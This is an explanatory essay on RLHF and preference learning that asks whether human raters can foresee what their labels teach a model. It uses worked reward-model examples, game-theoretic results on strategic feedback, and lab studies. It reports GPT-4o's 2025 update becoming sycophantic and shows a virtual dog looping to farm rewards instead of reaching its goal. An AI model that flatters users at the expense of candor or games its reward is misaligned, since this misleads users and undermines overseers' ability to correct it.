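# Can human raters predict what their labels will do to a model?

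## How a label changes a model, and what predicting its effect would involve

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgments to adjust how those systems behave. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, press a thumbs-up button, or rewrite a faulty sentence. Software records the judgment, and a training process may later use it, along with many others, to change the system. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces this approach to methods such as TAMER, in which people scored each action a software agent took, and to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games using people's comparisons between stretches of play.

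Raters rarely see what a system learns from their judgments. A rater is anyone whose judgment trains or adjusts a system. Raters include annotators, whom a company pays to label or compare outputs under instructions, and users, who give feedback while trying to get something else done. A label is one recorded judgment, such as a comparison, a thumbs-up or a category. Whether raters can predict what their labels will do depends a good deal on how training uses those labels to change the model.

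### From a click to a changed model

The best-known way for labels to change a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Lambert describes the standard method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a record of which answer the rater preferred.

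A preference pair holds very little information. Some interfaces let the rater express a strength of preference (Anthropic's early one had eight levels), but developers generally reduce this to a binary label before training, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen answer may not be good, because both answers may be wrong and the rater may have picked the less wrong one.

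The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Developers train it on the preference pairs, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater would pick A. The reward model gives the two answers the scores, or rewards, r(A) and r(B), which can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the rater picks A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores 3 higher, it is about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount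 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a reward doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices become more probable under this formula. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward the kinds of answers that scored well. Developers subtract from the score a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. In this method, a rater's label affects the language model only indirectly, by changing the reward model that scores answers the rater never saw.

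Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a reward model. Zhao gives the derivation. If the reinforcement learning stage reached its exact optimum under the penalty, the probability of each answer would be its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r shows that the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the change in their log-odds since the start of training. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives DPO's training rule.

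A thumbs-up rates a single answer, with no rejected answer to compare it with, so it needs different treatment. One method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. OpenAI has used thumbs ratings as a separate reward signal. Its April 2025 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals the company uses to teach its models. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that its reinforcement learning combines rewards from several sources and that their relative weights affect the result.

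Developers can use a rater's edit in at least two ways. They can treat the corrected text as a model answer and train the system to imitate it. OpenAI describes a training stage like this, which uses ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Developers can also treat the edit as a comparison. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adopts a formalism from Jeon and colleagues that treats corrections, comparisons and demonstrations as a person's choice of one option from a set. In that formalism, an edit is a choice of the new text over the old. The two methods can teach the model different things, because imitation pulls it toward the whole corrected text, including the parts the editor left alone, while a comparison carries information only about what changed.

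### One comparison, worked through

Prediction gets hard when, for example, a rater compares two answers that differ only in that one cites a source and flatters the user, while the other does neither. The rater chooses the first answer for its citation and gives no thought to the flattery.

Let the reward be a weighted sum of the two features,

r = w₁ × (citation) + w₂ × (flattery),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and both weights start at 0. Every answer then scores 0, and the formula gives the chosen answer a 50% chance of winning. Training changes each weight in proportion to two things: how far the predicted probability fell short of certainty, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and how much the two answers differ on that feature, here 1. One gradient step of size 1 therefore raises each weight by 0.5.

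The reward model now gives a flattering answer a probability of σ(0.5), about 62%, of beating a plain one, although the rater chose the answer for its citation. It gives a citing answer the same probability against a plain one. Between an answer that only cites and one that only flatters, it still gives each a 50% chance, so it has learned nothing about how citation compares with flattery, which was the only question the rater had an opinion about.

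The arithmetic is correct and the rater made no error, but one binary choice cannot determine two unknown weights. Zhao makes the same point with a medical question, where a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution, or how much brevity would have counted in a choice between two longer answers.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start from the same set-up, a linear reward inside the Bradley–Terry formula, but describe each answer with 4,096 numbers instead of two. They give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An onlooker assumes that the student liked the small classes, and nobody would think the student chose by alphabetical order. People discount irrelevant differences without noticing. The standard formula doesn't do this, so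 every difference between the options starts out as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

More data can undo the unwanted increase in the flattery weight. Suppose a second pair contains one answer that cites without flattering and one that flatters without citing, and the rater again picks the answer with the citation. The predicted probability of that choice was 50%, so the step is again 0.5. This time the chosen answer has the citation but not the flattery, so the citation weight rises to 1 and the flattery weight falls back to 0.

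| Comparison | Before any label | After the first label | After the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing and flattering vs. plain | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Flattering vs. plain | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Citing vs. plain | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Citing vs. flattering | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The same ambiguity arises with a language model, and it is probably worse, because two real answers differ in far more than two ways. The exact numbers don't carry over, because a real reward model learns its own features, and these change during training. The even split between citation and flattery also depends on both features having the same scale. If flattery had a value of 2 instead of 1, its weight would have risen by 1.0, twice as much as the citation's. A rater cannot know which features of an answer have large values inside the network.

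### Direction, scope and size

Feedback legibility is how well the person giving feedback can predict what it will change in the system. Splitting this prediction into three questions is useful because a rater could do well on one and badly on another.

Predicting the direction of a label's effect means predicting what the model will do more or less of. The rater in the example would have correctly predicted more citations but missed the flattery. The chosen answer can also become less likely, though a rater could reasonably expect the opposite. Lambert reports that DPO training often lowers the probability of both answers and lowers the rejected one further. Other answers must then become more likely, and some researchers have suggested that these are kinds of answer that do not appear in the training data at all.

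Scope is the range of other situations in which the change will show up. Predicting it means predicting how the model will generalize, or behave in cases unlike those it was trained on. In the example, the change shows up everywhere because the flattery weight is the same for every topic, so a label on a question about train timetables also raises the score of flattery in answers about chest pain. A real network may or may not treat the two topics separately. The situations also shift during training. Zhao describes a gap between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the optimized model later produces; the harder the optimization, the more often the reward model must score text unlike anything in its data. Developers try to limit the gap by collecting comparisons on recent versions of the same model, but raters still judge answers the model gave before it was trained on their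 labels.

The size of a label's effect depends on the other labels used in training. Suppose training averages its step over 1,000 pairs, and the rater's pair is the only one that differs in flattery. The flattery weight then rises by 0.0005, and the 62% becomes 50.01%. Order also matters, because the step shrinks as the model assigns the choice a higher probability. If the citation-and-flattery pair were used twice in a row, the first pass would add 0.5 to each weight and the second about 0.27. A label may also have no effect because it is discarded. Lambert notes that buyers of preference data expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Many labels now come from AI models instead of people. By his figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI comparison less than a cent. The developers of the latest models have not made public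 how they mix the two.

A rater who expects a single label to make no difference is right about that label, but the labels together can still change what the model rewards. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a flattering answer and a plain one of equal merit, and choose the flattering answer 600 times. The best-fitting reward model gives flattery a 60% chance of winning. Deleting any one of those 600 labels lowers that figure only to 59.96%, yet together they produce a reward for flattery that perhaps none of the raters wanted.

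The reinforcement learning stage can then enlarge it. If the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, the optimum described above raises that share to 14% when β is 1 and to about 86% when β is 0.1, even though the labels are the same.

A rater might try to predict the effect of a single label or of a whole dataset. The effect of a single label is the difference between the model trained with it and the model trained without it, with everything else held fixed. That difference depends on the other labels. In the worked example, the first label taught the model flattery, but it no longer did once the second label was added. The effect of a dataset is the difference that all the labels make together. To predict it, a rater needs some idea of how other people chose and what their choices had in common.

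### What an annotator, a user and a developer can see

Annotators work from instructions, often long ones that cover corner cases and priorities. The instructions give them some idea of what the developer wants, but not of how training on their labels will change the model. In the arrangement Lambert describes, a vendor sits between the annotators and the developer and delivers data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the early weeks for calibration. He observes that outsiders cannot check whether the finished model behaves in line with the instructions, because companies keep the process closed. He also leaves open whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

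Distance from the developer may affect what annotators attend to. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) surveyed 7 internal annotators and 24 external ones, who had only indirect contact with the people requesting the data. Both groups built conversations for a system that retrieves passages and writes an answer from them. The external annotators rated the ability to change the retrieved passages as less important than the internal ones did, but the two groups gave almost identical ratings to editing the written answer. The study attributes the difference to the disjointed feedback. That may be right, but the samples are small, the ratings are self-reported, and the groups could differ in other ways.

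Users know what they wanted from a conversation, which annotators often have to guess. But users have no instructions and may not know whether their feedback is used for training. Companies also use side-by-side choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to measure how well a model is doing, and the buttons look the same in either case. Users use the system again later, so they could notice a change, but they would have trouble tracing it to their own feedback.

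The developer has the widest view, because it has the whole dataset, knows how the signals are weighted, and can train a model twice, with and without some of the data, but it can still fail to foresee the result. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The model became markedly sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of candor. Tests before launch had generally looked good, and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The update changed several things at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode shows that people with access to the data, the training process and a trial with real users can misjudge the direction of a change.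 Prediction is difficult partly because a reward model stores what it has learned as numbers that people can't interpret by reading them, although Wojtowicz and colleagues have built software that puts some of a preference model's inferences into plain language.

This does not settle whether raters who can predict what their labels will do give better oversight than raters who just report which answer they prefer. Oversight quality is how reliably human feedback moves a system toward behavior its overseers would endorse on reflection. A rater who foresaw the flattery could have asked for a better pair or flagged the problem. But the same rater could also have started choosing labels for their expected effect, a practice known as strategic feedback, and the record would then no longer show what the rater thought of the answers. Individual foresight may also hardly matter if the pairs are varied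 enough for the accidental differences to cancel out, as they did after the second label in the example.

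## Theory: when foresight helps a rater and when it distorts the label

Most of the theory about strategic feedback comes from game theory, which treats the rater, the system and the other raters as players whose choices affect one another's results. In these models, foresight helps or harms depending mainly on whether the rater's interests match those of the other players, and on the assumptions built into the training process about why she chooses as she does.

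### A viewer who clicks only on horror

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model one user and one platform, such as a company that recommends films. The platform moves first, committing to a finite set of user profiles and an algorithm. Each profile gives the probability that a certain kind of user would click on each item. The algorithm turns the platform's current estimate of the user into recommendations. The user, who knows both the profiles and the algorithm, then picks a rule for responding. After each response, the platform multiplies the probability of each profile by the probability that the profile gave to that response, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

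A naive user always gives the response with the highest immediate payoff, so she behaves the same under any algorithm. A strategic user predicts which profile the platform will eventually settle on under each rule she might follow, then picks the rule with the highest long-run payoff after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from her natural behavior. The model counts only long-run payoffs, so a platform can't remove the incentive to act strategically by waiting longer before it uses her clicks.

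In their main example, the platform has three profiles: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on anything. Suppose the catalog has 100 films of each kind, and a viewer likes 60 of the horror films and 20 of the comedies. One recommendation in ten is random and the rest follow her profile. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only profile, which gave that click a probability of zero. The platform settles on the third profile, half her feed is comedy, and she likes 40% of what she sees. If she ignores every comedy, even the ones she likes, the platform settles on the horror-only profile. Horror then makes up 95% of her feed, and she clicks on 57% of her recommendations, which also benefits the platform because it earns money from clicks.

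Cen and colleagues prove that a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off if user and platform have identical payoffs. The same holds in the film example, even though the platform earns from every click and the user gains only from clicks on films she likes. She is in effect telling the platform that her taste in comedy is an exception, which the profiles have no room to record.

Her clicks can mislead the platform when it uses them to answer a different question. In its records, she never clicks on a comedy. Suppose the company considers a toxicity filter that would show flagged films one-twentieth as often, and the filter flags all the horror films and the 80 comedies she dislikes. If the company infers from those records that she has a 60% chance of clicking on any horror film, it predicts that her click rate will fall from 57% to 48%. In fact, she would switch to clicking only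 on comedies, her feed would fill up with the 20 she likes, and her click rate would rise to 82%. The company would probably reject the filter, even though it would benefit both of them.

More detailed profiles do not solve this. Cen and colleagues show that the prediction can be nearly as wrong as possible, even when the profiles can describe the user's behavior almost exactly and the new algorithm differs only slightly from the old one. Adding a profile can lower the platform's payoff, because it may remove the misreading that the user relied on and push her further from her natural behavior. With naive users, the platform can predict the results of a new algorithm to any desired accuracy, provided that the profiles are detailed enough and the algorithm treats similar users similarly.

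A chatbot that adapts to each user's own ratings would fit this model fairly well. Pooled training fits it less well, because one person's labels have little effect on the model she uses later, so she has little reason to plan ahead. However, developers of language models depend heavily on using labels on one model's answers to score another's, and strategic behavior spoils labels for that purpose.

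### Labels as votes

When a developer pools labels from many people, the result for each rater depends on what the others choose, much as in an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The simplest example is the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

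Borda counts give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If everyone is honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for a total of 1.4. C totals 0.4, so the reward model gives B the highest score. The majority can get its favorite by pretending to prefer C to B. This lowers B's total to 0.8 and raises C's to 1.0, so A, still at 1.2, has the highest total.

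| Majority (60%) reports | Minority (40%) reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C (true) | B > C > A (true) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| A > C > B | B > C > A (true) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| A > C > B | C > B > A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |
| A > B > C (true) | C > B > A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

The false reports change the winner and also damage the data. Every rater really prefers B to C, the only comparison on which they all agree, but after the majority misreports, the data show 60% of raters preferring C. If the minority responds by pretending to prefer C to B, C wins, and everyone gets an answer they like less than B. The majority would then do better by reporting truthfully again, after which the minority would too, and the cycle could start again.

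Manipulating the result takes a lot of foresight. A member of the majority would need to know roughly how the other raters rank the answers and how training combines the labels. She would also need others to misreport with her, because A overtakes B only if more than a third of the majority misreports. Annotators working alone would rarely meet these conditions. An organized group of users who wanted a chatbot to favor a product or cause might come closer to meeting them.

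A single rater can have much more influence if the developer fits a separate reward function to each person's labels and then combines them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods of this kind are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes expect a better result by misreporting. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. This gives her a large influence on the features that people do care about.

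Ruling out manipulation completely can make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can produce a model k times worse than the best possible one, measured by the raters' average payoff. Their proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter, which may serve the others badly, or always choose between the same two options.

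As a compromise, they propose taking the median of the raters' estimated weights for each feature, along with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the mean is 4. If the third rater exaggerates her weight to 900, the median stays at 2 but the mean rises to 301. Under fairly restrictive assumptions, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks as each rater supplies more labels. These results all concern the worst case, so they don't show that raters actually behave this way.

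### Teaching a learner that has the same goal

In the voting example, the raters wanted different things. When a rater and a developer want the same thing, they have no reason to deceive each other, and foresight can make a label more useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that receive the same payoff. Only the human knows what produces the payoff, and the robot has to learn it by watching her. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behavior, assumes that she is doing the task as well as she can. In the cooperative game, doing so is often not her best choice, because she also benefits from what the robot learns.

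They give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

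The human's best strategy is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well over those that perform the task best. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve larger versions of the game. In those solutions the human also teaches, and she gets a higher payoff because the robot interprets her behavior as teaching.

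These solutions assume that the human knows exactly how the robot learns, which is a strong assumption about a real person. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, notes that doing the task well may be easier than teaching optimally, because a teacher also has to think about the robot's learning. The robot may also have no information about whether the human is teaching or just doing the task.

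Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal human just pursues her goal, while a pedagogic human acts to teach a robot that assumes she is literal. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. In their example, a robot tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person walk to a destination. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

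Suppose the robot first thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person is literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot reaches this false conclusion half the time. The opposite mistake is milder, because a literal robot watching a teacher take the pavement is only less sure than it could be that grass is forbidden.

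Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a pedagogic robot

In the proof, each robot does as well as any robot could with the kind of human it assumes, which puts the first combination above the second and the third above the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because the proof assumes that, with a literal robot, teaching never does worse than literal behavior. Raters may lack the ability to teach this well. If a person has a wrong idea of how the robot learns, her attempts at teaching could easily be worse than just doing the task.

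They also tested the idea on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants crossed a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points, and each robot had to infer which colors were safe. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route and that their bonus would depend on how well that person did. The literal robot did best with these would-be teachers. It did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not trying to teach. One explanation for the results is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But in simulations, this inconsistency lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which would still have beaten the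 literal robot, so inconsistency can't be the full explanation.

The experiment involved only eight possible answers, far fewer than a reward model has to learn about. Still, the Bradley–Terry formula is literal in the same sense, because it treats a choice as a noisy report of which answer the rater prefers. The results give some reason to keep the formula literal even if a few raters try to teach the model.

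A comparison also gives a rater little control over what the model learns. Even if the rater in the citation-and-flattery example had foreseen the effect of her choice, choosing the plain answer would have lowered the weights on citations and flattery equally. Editing out the flattery or asking for a different pair would have taught the distinction, but most interfaces for comparing answers probably offer neither option. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may be a better use of effort than improving their guesses about their teachers.

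### What the developer is asking for

How much foresight a rater needs also depends on what her label is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they supply independent information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

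The extension role requires annotators to predict what the designers would want, rather than how the model will change. An annotator who asks which answer fits company policy can leave the effects of training to the company. The evidence role requires even less foresight. When annotators judge whether a medication dosage is correct, the consequences of the label don't affect the right answer, and thinking about them could only bias the label.

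The authority role does seem to require foresight. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, and his examples of suitable instructions ask directly about the label's use, such as whether the system should be unable to produce an output. He assigns this role to politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. A legislature can hardly govern well without knowing what its laws will do. But annotators who know what their labels will do have the same reason to misreport as the majority in the voting example, so strategic labels are a particular risk in the role where foresight matters most.

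Annotators often can't tell which role they have. Coyne cites InstructGPT's instructions, which told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard to apply. He expects such instructions to produce a jumble of labels, with some annotators following the company's views and others their own. Some might also report a judgment while others tried to steer the model, and the developer could not easily separate the two kinds of label afterward.

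### Does ignorance protect labels?

One could conclude that developers should keep raters uninformed about what their labels will do. A label is useful as evidence because it depends on the answers and on what the rater thinks of them. Once she knows what the label will do, it may also depend on her hopes for the model and her guesses about other raters. Cen and colleagues argue that such influences are extremely hard to remove afterward, because people act strategically for many different reasons. They also find that naive users' data stay reliable when the algorithm changes, which is probably the best theoretical support for keeping raters uninformed.

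But raters who don't know how a system works can still guess, and choose labels based on that guess. Cen and colleagues' model assumes that users understand the platform perfectly. They expect mistaken beliefs to make the distortions worse, but leave that case for future work. They also doubt that a platform can keep how it works secret for long. If it notices people using the "like" button strategically, it may start measuring how long they look at each post, until they find out and change how they scroll.

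They recommend removing the reason to act strategically while still letting people learn how the system works. By their definition, a trustworthy platform gives users nothing to gain from strategic behavior and guarantees naive users a minimum payoff. Without that guarantee, a platform that recommended only videos everyone hated would count as trustworthy, because nobody would have a reason to misreport. They suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them an easy way to report that the system has inferred their preferences wrongly. The horror fan could then watch her 20 comedies and mark them as exceptions.

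Honest labels can also train a model to give answers that are worse for users overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The users choose between answers that mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, and answers that leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that. Each label honestly reports a preference, but comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person. A high-income student who knew that her label would affect what poorer students see might choose differently. Her label would then be weaker evidence of her own preference, but it might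 improve oversight quality.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in real preference data from Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and others the less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness labels would not have been a good solution. The problem did not depend on misreporting, since even a rater who followed the helpfulness instructions perfectly helped to train a reward model that sometimes favored dangerous answers.

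Strategic behavior may also be too rare to justify keeping people uninformed. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect it to be "relatively limited" among users of recommender systems, if it exists at all. They argue that users rarely think through how the whole system will respond, and that those who do try to influence it are often just supporting a favorite artist or news outlet. They expect more strategic behavior from content creators and sellers, who have more at stake. But a laboratory experiment that Cen and colleagues cite found that over half of users consciously adapt their behavior to online platforms.

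The disagreement is partly about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues describe a listener who picks a song she doesn't much like so that the service will recommend more by the same artist. They count this as ordinary planning if she believes the service is acting in her interests, and as strategic only if she is working against it. By that standard the horror fan may not be strategic either, even though her clicks misrepresent her taste in comedy. The misrepresentation is a problem for someone training a model on the data, whatever her motive. Boutilier and colleagues also expect that if users told the system more about their preferences and it explained more about its recommendations, users would trust it more and have less incentive to manipulate it. If they are right, telling people more could make their feedback more honest, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't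 test this.

Paid annotators probably have even less reason than users to steer a model, since many of them may never use it, but they do have a reason to please whoever checks their work. Coyne notes that when OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, it generally rejected those who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. To pass such a test, an annotator has to predict what the researchers would say, and she can distort her labels to match that prediction without knowing how the labels will affect the model.

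## Laboratory studies of people teaching a learner

The theory of teaching usually assumes that a teacher knows how the learner will respond to her feedback. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the researchers control the learner and can compare what people meant by their feedback with what it did. The learners have included a simulated kitchen robot from 2006, a music recommender from 2012 and several virtual dogs. They were much simpler than a language model, which lets researchers work out exactly what each reward changed.

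### The same step, praised or punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between punishment (such as scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (such as praise or treats). The researchers recorded each setting as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

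The trainers did not actually influence the dog, because the researchers had scripted its behavior. For two rounds, some trainers watched it walk straight through the green squares, others watched it avoid them by a slow detour, and others watched it take the shortest permitted route. In the third round the dog took the detour for everyone, so all the trainers judged the same first step and differed only in what they had seen the dog do before.

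| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Individual responses varied widely, but the first group differed significantly from each of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. Comparison with the dog's past can't fully explain the feedback, because the middle group's dog was doing what it had always done, so that group should have given about zero. They may have been punishing the lack of progress.

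An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward cannot represent this pattern, because it stores one value for each action in each situation, whatever the learner was doing before. If the three groups were the same size, their average feedback would be about −6, so the algorithm would record the step as slightly bad, even for a dog that had been walking on the green squares.

TAMER, the older method in which people score each action an agent takes, stores values in this way. MacGlashan and colleagues used a small wheeled robot to show how this can go wrong. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

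The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the stored value of staying still. Suppose that value was 10, the value of moving forward was 6, and each new reward moves the stored value halfway toward the reward's own value. A reward of 1 then lowers the value of staying still from 10 to 5.5, which is below the value of moving forward. The trainer gave a positive reward for correct behavior, but she would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

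### Feedback as a comparison with current behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative is an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It treats feedback as an estimate of a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as it does now. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as it does now from s onward. The advantage is therefore positive when the action is better than the learner's current behavior and negative when it is worse.

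Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted route 3. For a dog that always crosses the green squares, V is 1, so the detour has an advantage of 1. Once the dog always takes the shortest permitted route, V is 3 and the detour has an advantage of −1. The advantage of the shortest permitted route falls from 2 to 0 as the dog learns it, which fits earlier findings that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

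COACH changes the learner's parameters in proportion to the feedback. Any positive feedback makes the latest action more likely, any negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The robot that unlearned what it was taught under TAMER would therefore have retained it under COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the feedback equals the advantage, the learner reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve its behavior.

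To give exactly that feedback, a trainer would need to know how likely the learner is to take each action, which in practice she has to estimate by watching. COACH therefore still requires her to judge accurately how the learner currently behaves, though she doesn't need to know how the algorithm stores rewards.

The wheeled robot learned all five target behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how well an ordinary person would do.

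### Rewards that a learner can collect forever

People also seem to use rewards as messages, which causes problems if the learner tries to accumulate them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compare two ways of understanding a biscuit given to a dog. The biscuit could be an incentive to repeat the action and get more biscuits, or it could be a signal that the action was right, from which the dog should work out what its owner wants.

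The two interpretations lead to the same behavior in simple tasks, such as pressing the correct lever once. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine squares. The dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four squares are a garden, which it should avoid.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. Walking straight to the house takes four steps and earns 4. The dog could instead go up twice, right once, down through two garden squares, and left to where it started. This loop earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the dog can repeat it indefinitely.

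A reward-maximizing learner usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, the walk to the house is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Going around the loop forever is worth about 4.1, so the dog never goes home. A dog that treated the same feedback as signals would have no reason to loop, because the owner had marked the steps into the garden as wrong.

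In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on each of the 24 possible moves on the grid. Of these, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop the dog could exploit. The six-step loop earned an average of 1.2 on a scale where a single reward could be at most 1. Most participants had the knowledge they needed to see the problem, since 35 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

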